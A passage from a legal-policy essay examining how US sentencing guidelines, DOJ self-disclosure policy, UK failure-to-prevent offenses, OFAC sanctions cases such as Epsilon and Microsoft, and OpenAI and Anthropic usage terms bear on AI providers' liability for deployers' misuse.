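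With a base fine of $10 million, a score of 5 has multipliers of 1.00 and 2.00, so the range is $10–20 million. The three-point credit for the program lowers the score to 2 and the multipliers to 0.40 and 0.80, which reduces both ends of the range by 60%, to $4–8 million. Other combinations work out as follows.

| Circumstances, with a $10 million base fine | Score | Fine range |
|---|---|---|
| A top executive took part, at a company with 5,000 or more employees | 10 | $20–40 million |
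| No adjustments | 5 | $10–20 million |
| Full cooperation and acceptance of responsibility, but no effective program | 3 | $6–12 million |
| Effective program only | 2 | $4–8 million |
| Effective program, full cooperation and acceptance of responsibility | 0 | $0.5–2 million |
| Prompt self-report, full cooperation and acceptance of responsibility, but no effective program | 0 | $0.5–2 million |

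Reporting the offense thus lowers the score more than having had a good program does, and a company that starts at 5 and receives the full five-point reduction for reporting reaches the lowest range. A good program can still help a company get that reduction, because a company can promptly report only what it has discovered.

The latest revision keeps the multipliers but raises the base fines. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2026 Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines, Policy Statements, and Official Commentary* (2026) adjusted the fine table for inflation, and the new amounts apply to offenses committed on or after November 1, 2026. The amount for a level 28 offense rises from $10 million to $15 million, and $10 million now corresponds to level 27.

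A company loses the credit if it unreasonably delays reporting an offense after learning of it, though it may take a reasonable time to investigate. It generally also loses the credit if a senior executive or someone who runs the compliance program took part in the offense, condoned it or was willfully ignorant of it. If the person involved was a less senior manager with substantial authority, or a senior executive of an organization with fewer than 200 employees, the judge presumes that the program was not effective, but the company may try to prove otherwise.

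A company can escape these consequences of a manager's involvement if it meets four conditions. Its compliance staff must report directly to the board or a board committee, the program must have detected the offense before outsiders did or were likely to, the company must have promptly told the authorities, and nobody running the program can have been involved. Whom the compliance staff report to can therefore decide whether a company with a guilty executive gets any credit for its program.

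A manager "condoned" an offense if he or she knew of it and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or end it. A manager was "willfully ignorant" of an offense if he or she did not investigate despite knowing of circumstances that would have led a reasonable person to do so. Suppose a provider's head of sales hears from two colleagues that an account manager is helping a fraudulent customer avoid checks, and decides not to ask about it. If a court convicts the provider over the account manager's conduct, that decision may already have disqualified the provider from the credit.

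The score also does not apply to every crime. The fine guidelines cover fraud, bribery and money laundering, among others, but not environmental crimes, for which the judge sets a fine under the general sentencing statutes. The judge must put a company on probation if it has 50 or more employees and still has no effective program at sentencing.

### The prosecutors' three questions

Most companies under investigation try to persuade prosecutors that their program is good before a judge considers it. Prosecutors use the Justice Department's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* to ask three main questions about a program, which are whether it is well designed, whether the company is applying it earnestly and in good faith, with adequate resources and authority, and whether it works in practice. They consider the program both as it was at the time of the offense and as it is when they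 decide whether to charge. Improvements made after the offense can therefore help a company with prosecutors, though they come too late for the three-point credit.

Prosecutors judge a program's design partly by whether the company has identified its real risks and written policies that address them. A provider with an excellent policy on biological weapons could still do badly here if most of its trouble came from fraud. To judge whether the program is applied in earnest, prosecutors ask, among other things, whether the compliance staff have enough experience, seniority and independence, whether they can get the data they need, and whether managers have overruled them for commercial reasons. To judge whether the program works in practice, they look at how the company tests it, investigates suspected misconduct and finds the underlying causes. A written policy alone would answer only part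 of the question about design.

The guidance has a section on third parties, such as agents, consultants and distributors, through whom companies have often paid bribes. Prosecutors ask whether the company had a business reason for using the third party, whether the contract described the services, whether the third party performed them, and whether the payment was proportionate to the work. They also ask how the company monitored the relationship, and whether it had the right to inspect the third party's books and used it. If due diligence turned up a warning sign, the company should be able to show how it responded. It should also keep track of third parties it has rejected or dismissed, so that nobody hires them later. Keeping track of them in this way would suit an AI provider well, since a deployer that has lost its account for fraud can return under another name.

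In 2024 the department added questions about artificial intelligence to its guidance. The deputy attorney general had told it to consider how companies reduce the risk of misusing AI, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *DOJ Announces Revisions to Corporate Compliance Guidance* reproduces the speech announcing the change. The new questions mostly concern a company's own use of AI in its business and compliance work. Prosecutors might, for example, ask a bank how it stops employees from using AI to forge approvals. They could ask a provider similar questions about its customers, but the guidance contains no clear instruction to do so.

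### What changed in March 2026

On March 10, 2026, the Justice Department adopted its first department-wide corporate enforcement policy. It covers every corporate criminal case except certain antitrust matters. The department announced that the policy replaces the separate policies of its divisions and of individual US attorneys' offices. The policy mainly encourages companies to report their own crimes. The department's *Voluntary Self Disclosure and Monitor Selection Policies* describes three possible outcomes.

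The department will decline to prosecute a company that voluntarily reports the misconduct, cooperates fully and corrects the problem, provided there are no aggravating circumstances. The company must still give up its profits from the offense and compensate victims. If the company cooperated and corrected the problem but does not qualify for that outcome, for example because it reported in good faith but too late, the department will normally offer a non-prosecution agreement. The agreement lasts less than three years, requires no independent monitor, and sets the fine 50–75% below the low end of the guideline range. In all other cases, prosecutors decide the form of the resolution, and Pillsbury reports that the fine reduction cannot exceed 50%.

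The discount applies on top of any reduction the company has earned through its culpability score. Suppose the company with a $10 million base fine reported in good faith but too late, then cooperated fully and accepted responsibility. Its score would be 3 and the low end of its fine range would be $6 million, so the agreement would reduce the fine to between $1.5 million and $3 million. If it had also had an effective program at the time of the offense, the low end would be $500,000 and the fine would be between $125,000 and $250,000.

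Much of this already applied in the Criminal Division, which had adopted a similar policy in May 2025. Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) identifies several differences. The earlier policy gave a fixed 75% reduction to companies that just missed a declination, so the new range gives prosecutors more room to reward better cooperation. Prosecutors can now hold a similar earlier offense against a company no matter how long ago it happened. A company that learns of misconduct from an internal whistleblower must now report it as soon as reasonably practicable and within 120 days; previously it had the full 120 days. Telling only a regulator or a state government generally does not count as voluntary disclosure. Debevoise's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) adds that the department continues to move away from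 imposing outside monitors, so a company's own testing of its program makes up more of the available evidence.

According to Paul, Weiss, the standards for correcting the problem are unchanged. The Department of Justice's 2025 *Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* calls for a company to analyze the root causes of the misconduct, discipline those responsible, including supervisors, and put an effective compliance program in place. The criteria for the program include its resources, the independence of its staff, how well it fits the company's risks, and whether the company has tested it. The company must also have kept its business records properly and controlled the use of messaging apps that delete messages automatically. A provider that routinely deletes prompts after 30 days to protect privacy is not obviously destroying records improperly. The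 provider would find it much harder to defend continuing to delete an account's prompts after an employee had reported a crime involving that account.

Under the 2025 text, full cooperation means disclosing everyone involved in the misconduct, including customers. A provider could therefore have to tell prosecutors a good deal about a deployer, but only if it was seeking leniency for its own crime.

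### Failing to prevent bribery and fraud in the UK

British law makes preventive procedures a defense. Under section 7 of the Bribery Act 2010, a company that does business in the UK commits an offense if a person associated with it pays a bribe to win business or another business advantage for it. Prosecutors do not have to prove that any director knew about the bribe. The company escapes conviction if it proves that it had "adequate procedures" designed to prevent such bribery. Government guidance sets out six principles for these procedures: proportionate procedures, commitment from top management, risk assessment, due diligence, communication and training, and monitoring and review.

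The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 created a similar offense of failing to prevent fraud, in force since September 1, 2025. It applies only to large organizations, which are those with at least two of the following: more than 250 employees, more than £36 million in turnover, and more than £18 million in assets. An associated person must have committed one of the listed frauds, intending to benefit the organization or its clients. The organization has a defense if it had the prevention procedures that it was reasonable to expect in all the circumstances, or if it was reasonable to have none. A provider would be unwise to rely on having no procedures, because the government's guidance says it will rarely be reasonable not to have assessed the risk.

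Under both laws, the prosecution must prove the underlying bribery or fraud beyond reasonable doubt. For its defense, the company must then prove on the balance of probabilities, meaning more likely than not, that its procedures were adequate or reasonable.

The 2018 case against Skansen Interiors, a London refurbishment company with about 30 employees, shows how hard this can be. Its managing director had arranged to bribe a project manager at a client company to win contracts worth about £6 million. Two payments totaling £10,000 went through, but the company stopped a third, of £29,000, after a new chief executive began an investigation. Skansen then reported itself to the authorities, but prosecutors still charged it with failing to prevent bribery.

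The company argued that its procedures were adequate for a small business working from one office. Its policies required honesty, its contracts prohibited bribery, and its payment controls had worked in the end. It also argued that it hardly needed a long document to tell employees not to pay bribes. The prosecution pointed out that Skansen had no specific anti-bribery policy at the time, had nobody responsible for compliance, and could produce no record of telling its staff about the new law. The jury convicted the company. By then it was dormant and had no assets, so the judge could only give it an absolute discharge, which is a conviction without punishment.

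This was the first time a jury had considered the adequate-procedures defense. Juries don't give reasons, so nobody can say which gap was decisive, and one verdict does not bind later courts. Still, the verdict is discouraging for a company that plans to rely on general statements about integrity. The case also shows how much depends on prosecutors, because a company that reported itself and cooperated as Skansen did might well have avoided charges under the American policy of 2026.

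### Eleven organizations out of 4,946

American judges almost never give the three-point credit. Of the 4,946 organizations that federal courts sentenced in fiscal years 1992–2021, only 11 received it, or about one in 450, according to *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (Grilli, Maass and Ray, 2022), a history published by the U.S. Sentencing Commission. In fiscal year 2025, one organization out of 110 received it, according to the Commission's *Organizations Section*.

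Those totals somewhat overstate how reluctant judges are to grant it, because many of the organizations could not have received it. Courts applied the fine guidelines to only 36 of the 110 organizations in 2025, and about a quarter of the offenses in the longer period were environmental. Many other companies had disqualified themselves or nearly done so. Of those sentenced under the fine guidelines in the longer period, 58.3% had their scores raised because managers took part in the crime or tolerated it. Of all the organizations, 89.6% had no compliance program at all.

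Sentencing figures can't show whether compliance programs work. Programs rarely earn credit at sentencing, and companies that have them rarely appear in the data, but many of the cases where a program worked may never reach a sentencing judge. A company with a good program may prevent the crime, or catch it early and report it, and prosecutors may then decline to charge. It may also negotiate a non-prosecution agreement. The companies that are sentenced are therefore disproportionately those whose programs were missing or bad.

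Grilli and colleagues cautiously infer that lacking an effective program "may be a contributing factor" in prosecutions, but even that is hard to test with these data. About 70% of the sentenced organizations had fewer than 50 employees, and small firms often have no formal program whether or not they break the law. Testing whether programs make a difference would require knowing how many similar firms without programs were never prosecuted. It would be better to study investigated companies and compare prosecutors' decisions with the quality of each program, but most investigations that end without charges stay private. The new policy may help a little if the department publishes every declination under it, continuing the Criminal Division's 2025 practice.

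We also can't infer much from the typical defendant about how a court would treat a major AI provider. The median fine over the 30 years was $100,000, while the average was more than $9 million, so a few very large cases account for most of the money. For a large company, the compliance program probably matters most in negotiations with prosecutors, which these statistics do not measure.

### Customers are not agents

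All of these rules mainly concern crimes by people acting for the company. This limit matters greatly to providers because a deployer is usually a customer acting for itself.

The Sentencing Commission defines an agent as an individual "authorized to act on behalf of the organization", such as a director, an employee or an independent contractor. According to its commentary, section 8B2.1 is aimed at crimes for which the organization would be vicariously liable, meaning liable because its agent committed them. Grilli and colleagues recount that the 1990 draft of the guidelines described an effective program as due diligence to prevent and detect crime by the organization's agents. British law is a little wider, since an associated person can be anyone who performs services for the company or on its behalf, but buying a service from the company does not count as performing one for it.

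When the letter-writing company produces thousands of false invoices through a provider's API, the quality of the provider's preventive program does not affect its criminal liability in the United States or its liability for failing to prevent fraud in the UK. In the United States, the company is not the provider's agent, so its fraud is not the provider's crime, and there is no offense for which a compliance program could reduce the punishment. In the UK, the provider does not commit the offense, because the company is neither performing services for the provider nor trying to benefit it.

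This distinction matters because a manufacturer tells its distributor what to sell and on whose behalf, and the distributor's bribe wins business for the manufacturer. These laws are partly meant to stop companies from profiting by looking away while their agents break the law for them. Like a manufacturer, a provider agrees to the business relationship, earns money from it and can often end it, but it may earn only a few dollars in fees from a deployer's false invoices. A large account can tempt a provider to look away, as revenue from infringing subscribers tempted Cox employees, but the temptation is usually weaker than in a bribery case.

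The criminal rules can still apply to a provider in two situations. The first is when its own employees knowingly help a criminal customer. If an account manager learns that a deployer is defrauding people and, to keep the commission, coaches it on how to avoid the provider's filters, the account manager may be guilty of aiding the fraud. The provider may then be guilty too, because the account manager was its agent and acted partly for its benefit. Relevant precautions include training, a confidential reporting line and sales incentives that do not reward employees for staying silent about a customer's crimes.

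The other situation is when a business customer also sells for the provider. A reseller that buys access and resells it on its own account is probably not the provider's agent, but a sales partner authorized to find customers and negotiate contracts for the provider may well be. If the partner lies to a hospital about a model's accuracy to win the provider a contract, a large enough provider could face the British fraud offense, as long as the case has a sufficient connection to the UK. The partner's actual role matters more than its title in the contract.

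Ordinary deployers fall outside both situations, so the criteria apply to them only by analogy. Some criteria transfer fairly easily. A provider can assess which kinds of customer are most likely to cause harm, give its enforcement staff enough money and authority, test whether its controls work, and correct them after an incident. Other criteria fit poorly because the provider cannot promote, train or discipline a customer's employees, and its main sanction, closing the account, resembles ending a business relationship more than disciplining a worker. The guidelines also set a low standard for how a company deals with its business partners. A large organization should, "as appropriate", encourage the small organizations it does business with to adopt effective programs of their own.

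A court in a negligence case might still find the criteria useful as a description of how serious companies prevent wrongdoing, but it doesn't have to treat a program that satisfies section 8B2.1 as reasonable care toward a deployer's victims. Sanctions law fits the relationship between provider and deployer more closely, because it can penalize a company for the customers it serves as well as for what its own people do.

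## How sanctions and export law judge sales through intermediaries

American economic sanctions forbid dealings with certain people, companies, governments and places, and the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) enforces them. OFAC's main list names thousands of people and organizations with whom Americans generally may not do business. The ban also covers unlisted companies in which listed persons own 50% or more. Other sanctions prohibit most trade with a whole country, such as Cuba or North Korea. The rules apply to services as well as goods, so a provider could break them by selling a listed company access to its API.

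The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces separate export controls on goods, software and technology, mainly those with both civilian and military uses. It keeps its own list of restricted foreign organizations, the Entity List.

### Liability without fault

According to OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026), an American company can in many cases owe a civil penalty even if it neither knew nor had reason to know that its conduct was prohibited. For example, if a company on a sanctions list opens an account under a false name with convincing forged documents, the provider may have violated the rules even if it checked everything a careful business would check.

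The provider's care matters afterwards, when OFAC decides how to respond. OFAC can take no action, send a cautionary letter, formally find a violation without a fine, impose or negotiate a fine, or refer the case for criminal investigation. A company that was deceived despite a good compliance program has a strong argument for one of the milder responses, but OFAC doesn't have to choose one.

Some sanctions rules do require fault. Section 560.204 of the Iran regulations forbids an American company to supply goods, technology or services to someone in a third country if it knows, or has reason to know, that these are intended specifically for Iran. The knowledge requirement does not cover direct sales, so a company can be liable for selling to Iran without knowing it.

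What a company knew also affects the size of any fine. Under its *Economic Sanctions Enforcement Guidelines* (2009), OFAC considers whether the company should have known of the conduct from readily available information and reasonable due diligence. It looks mainly at what managers and supervisors knew. If the company's business arrangements kept it from knowing, OFAC also considers whether they were set up for that purpose or for a legitimate reason.

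### Thirty-nine shipments to Dubai

The federal appeals court in Washington considered what counts as reason to know in *Epsilon Electronics, Inc. v. TREA, et al* (Griffith and Silberman, 2017). Epsilon, a California wholesaler, sold stereos, video players and other accessories for cars. Between 2008 and 2012 it sent 39 shipments, worth about $3.4 million, to Asra International, a distributor in Dubai.

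In 2011 OFAC learned that a package had gone from Epsilon's headquarters to an address in Tehran three years earlier. Epsilon's president denied knowing about it and suggested that a junior employee had sent it. Later that year OFAC discovered that a Dubai bank had been wiring money to Epsilon on Asra's behalf, so it looked at Asra's website.

The site was public and in English. Its contact page listed addresses in Dubai and Tehran. It advertised ten years in the Iranian market and 150 sales agents in different Iranian cities, and every dealer it listed was in Iran. Epsilon had copied pictures from the site into a gallery on its own website, and visitors reached the gallery by clicking on an Iranian flag. OFAC found old versions of the gallery in the Internet Archive. Epsilon blamed the flag on a web developer it had told to suggest a "widespread global presence", but it did not explain the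 pictures.

In January 2012 OFAC closed its inquiry into the Tehran package with a warning letter and no fine. Epsilon then sent Asra five more shipments. OFAC concluded that all 39 shipments had violated section 560.204, and in July 2014 it fined Epsilon $4,073,000.

Epsilon mainly argued that it had violated nothing unless the goods reached Iran, which OFAC had not proved. The court held that an exporter commits the violation when it ships goods with reason to know that the buyer means to send them to Iran, whether or not they arrive. Epsilon also claimed that exporters were safe once their goods had entered a foreign distributor's general inventory, but the court found no such exception in the regulation.

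The court then divided the shipments by date. When Epsilon sent the first 34, all the information available to it suggested that Asra sold only in Iran. The court upheld OFAC's finding on those shipments under a lenient standard, which requires an agency to have substantial evidence but not to show that its conclusion is more likely than not to be correct. The court did not decide whether it would be enough for a distributor to sell mostly in Iran.

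The five shipments in 2012 were less clear, because an Asra manager had emailed Epsilon about a shop he was planning in Dubai. He worried about whether the products could stand the heat and complained about a rival shop, and one of Epsilon's owners assured him that the Dubai market was his. The emails may have been honest, or the two companies may have staged them because they knew that OFAC was investigating. OFAC's penalty notices did not mention the emails. OFAC also had not explained why Epsilon would knowingly risk a $250,000 fine on either of two shipments worth little more than $100 each.

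The court told OFAC to reconsider the five later shipments. It also told OFAC to reconsider the whole fine, because OFAC had apparently treated those shipments as a reason to punish the earlier ones more heavily. Judge Silberman would have sent back all 39 because he thought OFAC had been unclear about whether it found that the goods had reached Iran.

OFAC then withdrew the penalty notice and settled for $1.5 million. OFAC's *Enforcement Information for September 13, 2018* (2018) counted Epsilon's lack of a compliance program against it, and its small size, clean record and partial cooperation in its favor. By then Epsilon had stopped doing business with Asra and adopted a compliance program.

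The case suggests that a provider should at least read its resellers' websites. If one of them advertised access to the provider's model for customers in Iran, the provider could hardly say it had no reason to know. The case also shows that a company's reason to know can change from one sale to the next, so the provider needs dated records of what it learned about a reseller and when. Epsilon's best evidence was ordinary sales emails. It also had a contract, signed in February 2012, that allowed Asra to sell only where American law permitted, but it did not give this to OFAC when it answered the charges. The contract could not have helped much with the first 34 shipments, because Epsilon sent them before it was signed.

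### Red flags

The Commerce Department's "Know Your Customer" guidance, part of the export regulations, lists warning signs for exporters. These red flags include a buyer who is reluctant to say what the product is for, an order that does not fit the buyer's line of business, a buyer who turns down routine installation or training, and a freight company named as the final destination. If there are none, an exporter can generally rely on what the customer says, but if there is one, the exporter must inquire further and should not go ahead while the doubt remains.

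The guidance also warns exporters not to blind themselves, for example by telling salespeople not to discuss how a customer will use the product. A company that avoids bad news in this way is still liable, and the avoidance usually counts against it.

Some red flags have equivalents for an AI provider. A reseller may refuse to say who its customers are, or a small bakery may ask for a model with advanced hacking abilities. These signs are useful because they appear before the provider grants access, but a customer with a plausible business and a well-prepared story will show none of them.

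### Five components and ten causes

OFAC doesn't require companies to have a compliance program, but it often treats not having one as a reason for a heavier fine. In 2019 OFAC published a framework with five components: management commitment, risk assessment, internal controls, testing and auditing, and training. Most of the framework resembles the program that American sentencing guidelines describe, but some details are specific to sanctions.

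Senior managers should appoint a sanctions officer. The company should assess the risk that its customers, intermediaries, products and locations bring it into contact with sanctioned parties. It should assess new customers using both independent research and the information they provide, and reassess its risk when it buys another company.

The internal controls must keep up with frequent changes to the sanctions lists. If they fail a test, the company should add a temporary safeguard until it can fix the cause. It should train the relevant employees at least once a year and, where appropriate, train customers and business partners too.

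The framework also lists ten root causes of past violations. The examples below apply them to AI providers.

| Root cause | How it might arise at an AI provider |
|---|---|
| No formal compliance program | A start-up sells worldwide and has nobody responsible for sanctions |
| Misunderstanding the rules | Managers assume that online access does not count as exporting a service |
| Helping foreign affiliates or others do forbidden business | American headquarters approves a foreign subsidiary's contract with a listed company |
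| Supplying American goods or services to sanctioned parties from abroad | An overseas reseller buys access and sells it to customers in Iran |
| Passing payments for forbidden business through American banks | A foreign provider accepts dollars for a sale to a sanctioned country |
| Faulty screening software | The software recognizes "Havana" but not "Habana" |
| Poor checks on customers | The provider records a customer's name but not its owners |
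| Scattered compliance staff | One office rejects a customer and another accepts it |
| Unusual payment or business practices | A customer asks the provider to bill an unrelated company |
| Misconduct by individuals, especially managers | A sales manager enters a false customer name |

A company can have several of the five components on paper and still fail to prevent violations. Morrison Foerster's *OFAC's Framework for Sanctions Compliance and its Impact on Recent Enforcement Cases* describes two examples. At Jereh Group, whose sales team diverted shipments to Iran, an outside review found that employees could easily get around the controls unnoticed. The cosmetics company e.l.f. audited its suppliers, but the auditors missed the North Korean materials in most of the false eyelash kits it sold. An AI provider that relies on audits of its deployers should therefore find out whether those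 audits would catch the violations it is worried about.

### What a violation costs

OFAC sets a base penalty, then adjusts it for the circumstances. The base depends on whether the company disclosed the violation voluntarily and whether the violation was "egregious", meaning particularly serious. According to JD Supra, OFAC gives most weight to recklessness or willfulness and to what the company knew when deciding whether a case is egregious. OFAC may also consider whether the company had an effective compliance program at the time.

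For most sanctions, the maximum fine for each violation is the greater of $377,700 and twice the value of the transaction. The Federal Register (2025) published the dollar figure and the current penalty matrix in January. Agencies normally raise such figures every year, but Vought (2026), in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, told them to keep the 2025 amounts because a government shutdown had prevented the collection of the necessary price data.

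Suppose a provider makes one $20,000 sale of API access to a listed company. The base penalty would be as follows.

| | Not egregious | Egregious |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntarily disclosed | $10,000 (half the value of the sale, up to $188,850) | $188,850 (half the legal maximum) |
| Not voluntarily disclosed | $25,000 (the scheduled amount for a sale of $10,000 to just under $25,000) | $377,700 (the legal maximum) |

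Disclosure reduces the base penalty by half or more, but avoiding an egregious finding reduces it by about 93% without disclosure and 95% with it. If OFAC accepts a compliance program as evidence that the provider was careful, the program may reduce the penalty more when OFAC decides whether the case is egregious than it would later, as one of the factors that adjust the base penalty.

The amounts apply to each violation. If the provider made the same sale every month for a year, for a total of $240,000, OFAC could count twelve violations. Without voluntary self-disclosure, the base penalty would then be $300,000 if the case was not egregious and about $4.5 million if it was.

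A company gets credit for disclosing a violation only if it reports it before, or at the same time as, a government agency discovers that violation or a similar one. It also gets no credit if a third party that blocked or rejected a transaction is required to report the same violation and does so. For example, if a bank blocks a listed customer's payment and reports it, the provider loses the credit even if it reported first. Substantial cooperation can still reduce the base penalty, generally by 25–40%.

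### Microsoft's indirect customers

In April 2023 Microsoft agreed to pay OFAC $2,980,265.86 over 1,339 apparent sanctions violations. Between 2012 and 2019 it had supplied about $12.1 million of software and services to customers in sanctioned places and to more than 100 listed or otherwise blocked parties, including major Russian companies. OFAC (2023) attributed the violations partly to Microsoft's poor information about who was buying from its distributors and resellers.

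In Russia, a Microsoft subsidiary worked with resellers to find customers and negotiate bulk deals. The reseller agreed on the final price and signed the supply contract with the customer, and Microsoft's Irish subsidiary billed the reseller once a year. In some sales programs, the resellers did not give Microsoft complete or accurate information about the final customers, and Microsoft did not get it by other means. Those customers downloaded the software, activated it with product keys and managed updates through systems that relied partly on Microsoft's American servers. OFAC treated Microsoft as having provided them with software and services, even though the sales went through resellers.

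The same reasoning could apply to a reseller of API access. The reseller may sign the contract and collect the money, but every request from its customers runs on the provider's computers or a cloud company's. OFAC might therefore say that the provider was serving a sanctioned customer directly. In that case the provider could be liable even if it had no reason to know it was serving that customer, unlike Epsilon, which sent its goods to a middleman and played no further part in delivering them.

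Microsoft also missed sanctioned customers it could have identified. Its screening did not combine the names, addresses and tax numbers held in different databases. It did not detect companies owned by sanctioned persons, or sanctioned names written in Cyrillic or Chinese, although many customers in Russia and China had given their details in those scripts. When OFAC added names to its sanctions list, Microsoft was sometimes slow to check them against its existing customers.

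Some Microsoft employees evaded the company's screening, so better screening would not have prevented every violation. After Microsoft rejected a subsidiary of Stroygazmontazh, a sanctioned Russian oil and gas company, employees in Russia successfully placed orders for the subsidiary under a pseudonym. BIS's *Microsoft To Pay Over $3.3m In Total Combined Civil Penalties* (2023) describes similar conduct involving two organizations on the Entity List, one of which builds warships for the Russian navy. Employees ordered licenses in other parties' names or added them to the agreements of affiliates that were not on the list. BIS imposed its own penalty of $624,013, with a credit of $276,382 for the OFAC settlement.

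OFAC found that Microsoft had shown "reckless disregard" for sanctions and had reason to know what was happening, yet it classified the case as non-egregious. That classification and Microsoft's voluntary disclosure of the violations brought the base penalty down to $5,960,531.72, which OFAC then halved. Microsoft paid OFAC less than 1% of the legal maximum of about $404.6 million, and about a quarter of the value of the forbidden sales. This suggests that the fine alone would be a weak reason for a large company to spend heavily on prevention.

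Microsoft received the reduction for what it did after discovering the problem. It had found the violations in a review it started voluntarily, and it then examined thousands of past transactions with the help of more than 20 Russian-speaking lawyers. It closed the blocked customers' accounts and disabled their license keys. It also cut the number of its Russian resellers, vetted the rest extensively and required a special review of Russian service contracts, including a check of who the final customer was.

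Microsoft also rebuilt its screening, which now checks customers continually instead of only when they buy. A team that collectively speaks 16 foreign languages investigates possible matches, and compliance staff who do not report to sales test the program every quarter. Microsoft dismissed or otherwise disciplined the Russian employees responsible. These steps are a useful model for a provider that sells through resellers, though OFAC published no evidence of how many sanctioned customers the new system catches.

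### Checking names and detecting conduct

All this would do little to stop the letter-writing company from producing false invoices. Neither the company nor its owners are on any list, and it operates in a country where the provider is free to sell. Its stated purpose is believable and might have been true when it opened the account. It would pass Microsoft's improved screening every day, because the danger lies in what it asks the model to write.

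Sanctions screening is easier than detecting fraud in one important respect, because the government decides who is forbidden and publishes most of the names. A listed company may not buy the service even for harmless work, so the provider doesn't need to read its requests. If a customer merely shares a name with a listed person, an identity document will often show that they are different people. Nobody can list in advance the customers who will commit fraud, and a request for a thousand invoices may be part of a fraud or routine billing.

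For the same reason, strict liability is harder to justify for misuse than for sanctions violations. A company can usually avoid sanctioned customers by carefully checking lists, ownership and location, though a good forgery may occasionally defeat these checks. But a provider can't check in advance whether an honest customer will turn to crime or have its API key stolen.

Sanctions enforcement sometimes depends on data that a company collects while serving a customer. Morrison Foerster's *OFAC Year-in-Review 2021 Part II* reports that Payoneer, an online payment company, paid $1.38 million over 2,220 transactions it processed for parties in sanctioned places. OFAC said that billing, shipping and IP addresses gave Payoneer reason to know where its users were. An AI model provider holds similar data and should expect regulators to ask whether it used them. But Payoneer only needed to know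 where its users were, whereas a provider trying to detect invoice fraud has to judge what users are doing.

Export controls come somewhat closer to judging conduct, because they can depend on what the customer intends to do with a product. A provider that knows a deployer wants its model for missile design can refuse for that reason. But a criminal deployer is unlikely to disclose its purpose, so the provider will often learn of it only from the requests sent to the model.

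The principle that a company should not avoid learning bad news also applies to AI. A hospital may have good privacy reasons for asking a provider not to keep its prompts, and the OFAC guidelines recognize that a business can have legitimate reasons for an arrangement that limits what it knows. A provider would find it much harder to defend the same arrangement with a reseller that will not identify its customers, especially if the provider had already received complaints.

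Sanctions law requires companies to keep full and accurate records of covered transactions for ten years. A provider's contracts, invoices and screening results would probably satisfy much of that requirement. These records could show who bought access to a model and who approved the sale, but they would contain almost nothing about how the customer used the model.

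## Contract terms and usage policies

A provider normally uses its contract to tell deployers what they may not do with a model. A usage policy takes little effort to write, so having one is weak evidence of care. A court or regulator will learn more from what the provider requires of deployers, what the contract allows it to do if they don't comply, and whether it has ever taken such action.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic forbid

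OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) and Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, both revised in November 2026, forbid fraud, attacks on other people's computers, sexual exploitation of children, and work on biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, among many other things. The letter-writing company's thousands of false invoices would violate both policies.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's usage policies differ more on lawful activities. OpenAI forbids political campaigning, lobbying and real-money gambling. Anthropic forbids deceptive political content, such as fabricated endorsements, but not campaigning itself. A company that writes campaign letters for candidates could therefore build on Claude but not on OpenAI's models, as long as it did not hide that a machine wrote its mass mailings.

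Anthropic is often the more specific of the two. It names fake reviews, networks of supposedly independent websites, and misleading material planted for AI systems to pick up. This specificity helps in a dispute, because a customer running a fake-review business can't easily claim to have misunderstood the rules.

Both companies also restrict the use of their models' outputs to train other models. OpenAI now forbids customers to produce training data, scoring rubrics or feedback for models meant to replace its own, and argues that such training can pass on capabilities without the safeguards. This safety argument is fair, but the rule also protects OpenAI from competitors, and a court deciding a fraud victim's claim would have little reason to count it as a precaution.

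### Conditions for high-risk uses and minors

Some uses are allowed only under certain conditions. OpenAI forbids deployers from automating high-stakes actions in areas such as housing, employment, credit and medicine without human review. Deployers also may not offer tailored advice that requires a license unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved.

Anthropic defines review more exactly. In eleven areas, a qualified person with the authority to change the model's recommendation must meaningfully review it before anyone acts on it, and the deployer must tell the person affected that it used AI. Suppose the letter-writing company adds a feature for employers. If an employer has rejected an applicant, the model can write the rejection letter without a qualified reviewer, because it is only carrying out the employer's decision. If the model ranks the applicants, the employer needs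 a qualified reviewer and must tell the applicants that it used AI. Anthropic waives the review for some decisions that wholly favor the person, such as paying an insurance claim.

It has similar rules for equipment that acts on Claude's outputs without human approval and could injure someone. A qualified person must be able to stop the equipment at any time, and something other than the model must enforce limits such as a maximum speed or dose.

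A provider can check these conditions by asking a deployer about who reviews the recommendations, what training they have and how often they overrule the model. If it never asks, it is relying on the deployer's promise. Someone who approves 500 rankings an hour is not really reviewing them, but the provider might not be able to tell that from the API traffic.

Providers depend heavily on deployers to protect minors, because deployers are usually better placed to find out how old their users are. In May 2024, Anthropic's *Updating our Usage Policy* announced that organizations could build products for minors if they met certain conditions, though Anthropic kept its own consumer apps closed to anyone under 18. Those organizations must now follow extra guidelines as well as the law. OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 forbids deployers from letting minors use its services without the consent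 of a parent or guardian. OpenAI's usage policy bans exposing minors to graphic content, encouraging them to diet unhealthily, and engaging them in sexual or violent role-play.

Anthropic also requires consumer chatbots to disclose that they are AI, either at the start of each session or in the product's interface. Anthropic can check this without the deployer's help by opening the product.

### What a breach lets the provider do

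The commercial contract gives the provider the power to enforce its usage policy. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* date from June 2025 and were still current in October 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms. OpenAI replaced its May 2025 agreement on January 1, 2026, but ConductAtlas still lists a breach of OpenAI's policies as a ground for suspension.

| | OpenAI (May 2025 agreement, except where noted) | Anthropic |
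|---|---|---|
| End users | The deployer must not permit them to break the policies, and is responsible for what they do | They must comply, and the deployer is responsible for all activity under its account |
| Resale | No reselling of account access; since November 2026, prior approval for platforms that give others direct access to models | Only with express approval |
| Information | The deployer must keep its account details accurate | The deployer must answer reasonable requests, including ones to verify its identity and use |
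| Suspension | For breaking the agreement or policies, or where the law or a security emergency requires it | On a reasonable belief that the deployer or an end user is breaking the rules, among other grounds |
| Termination | For a material breach that the deployer does not cure within 30 days of notice | The same, or for any reason on 30 days' notice; immediately if serving the customer appears to be illegal |
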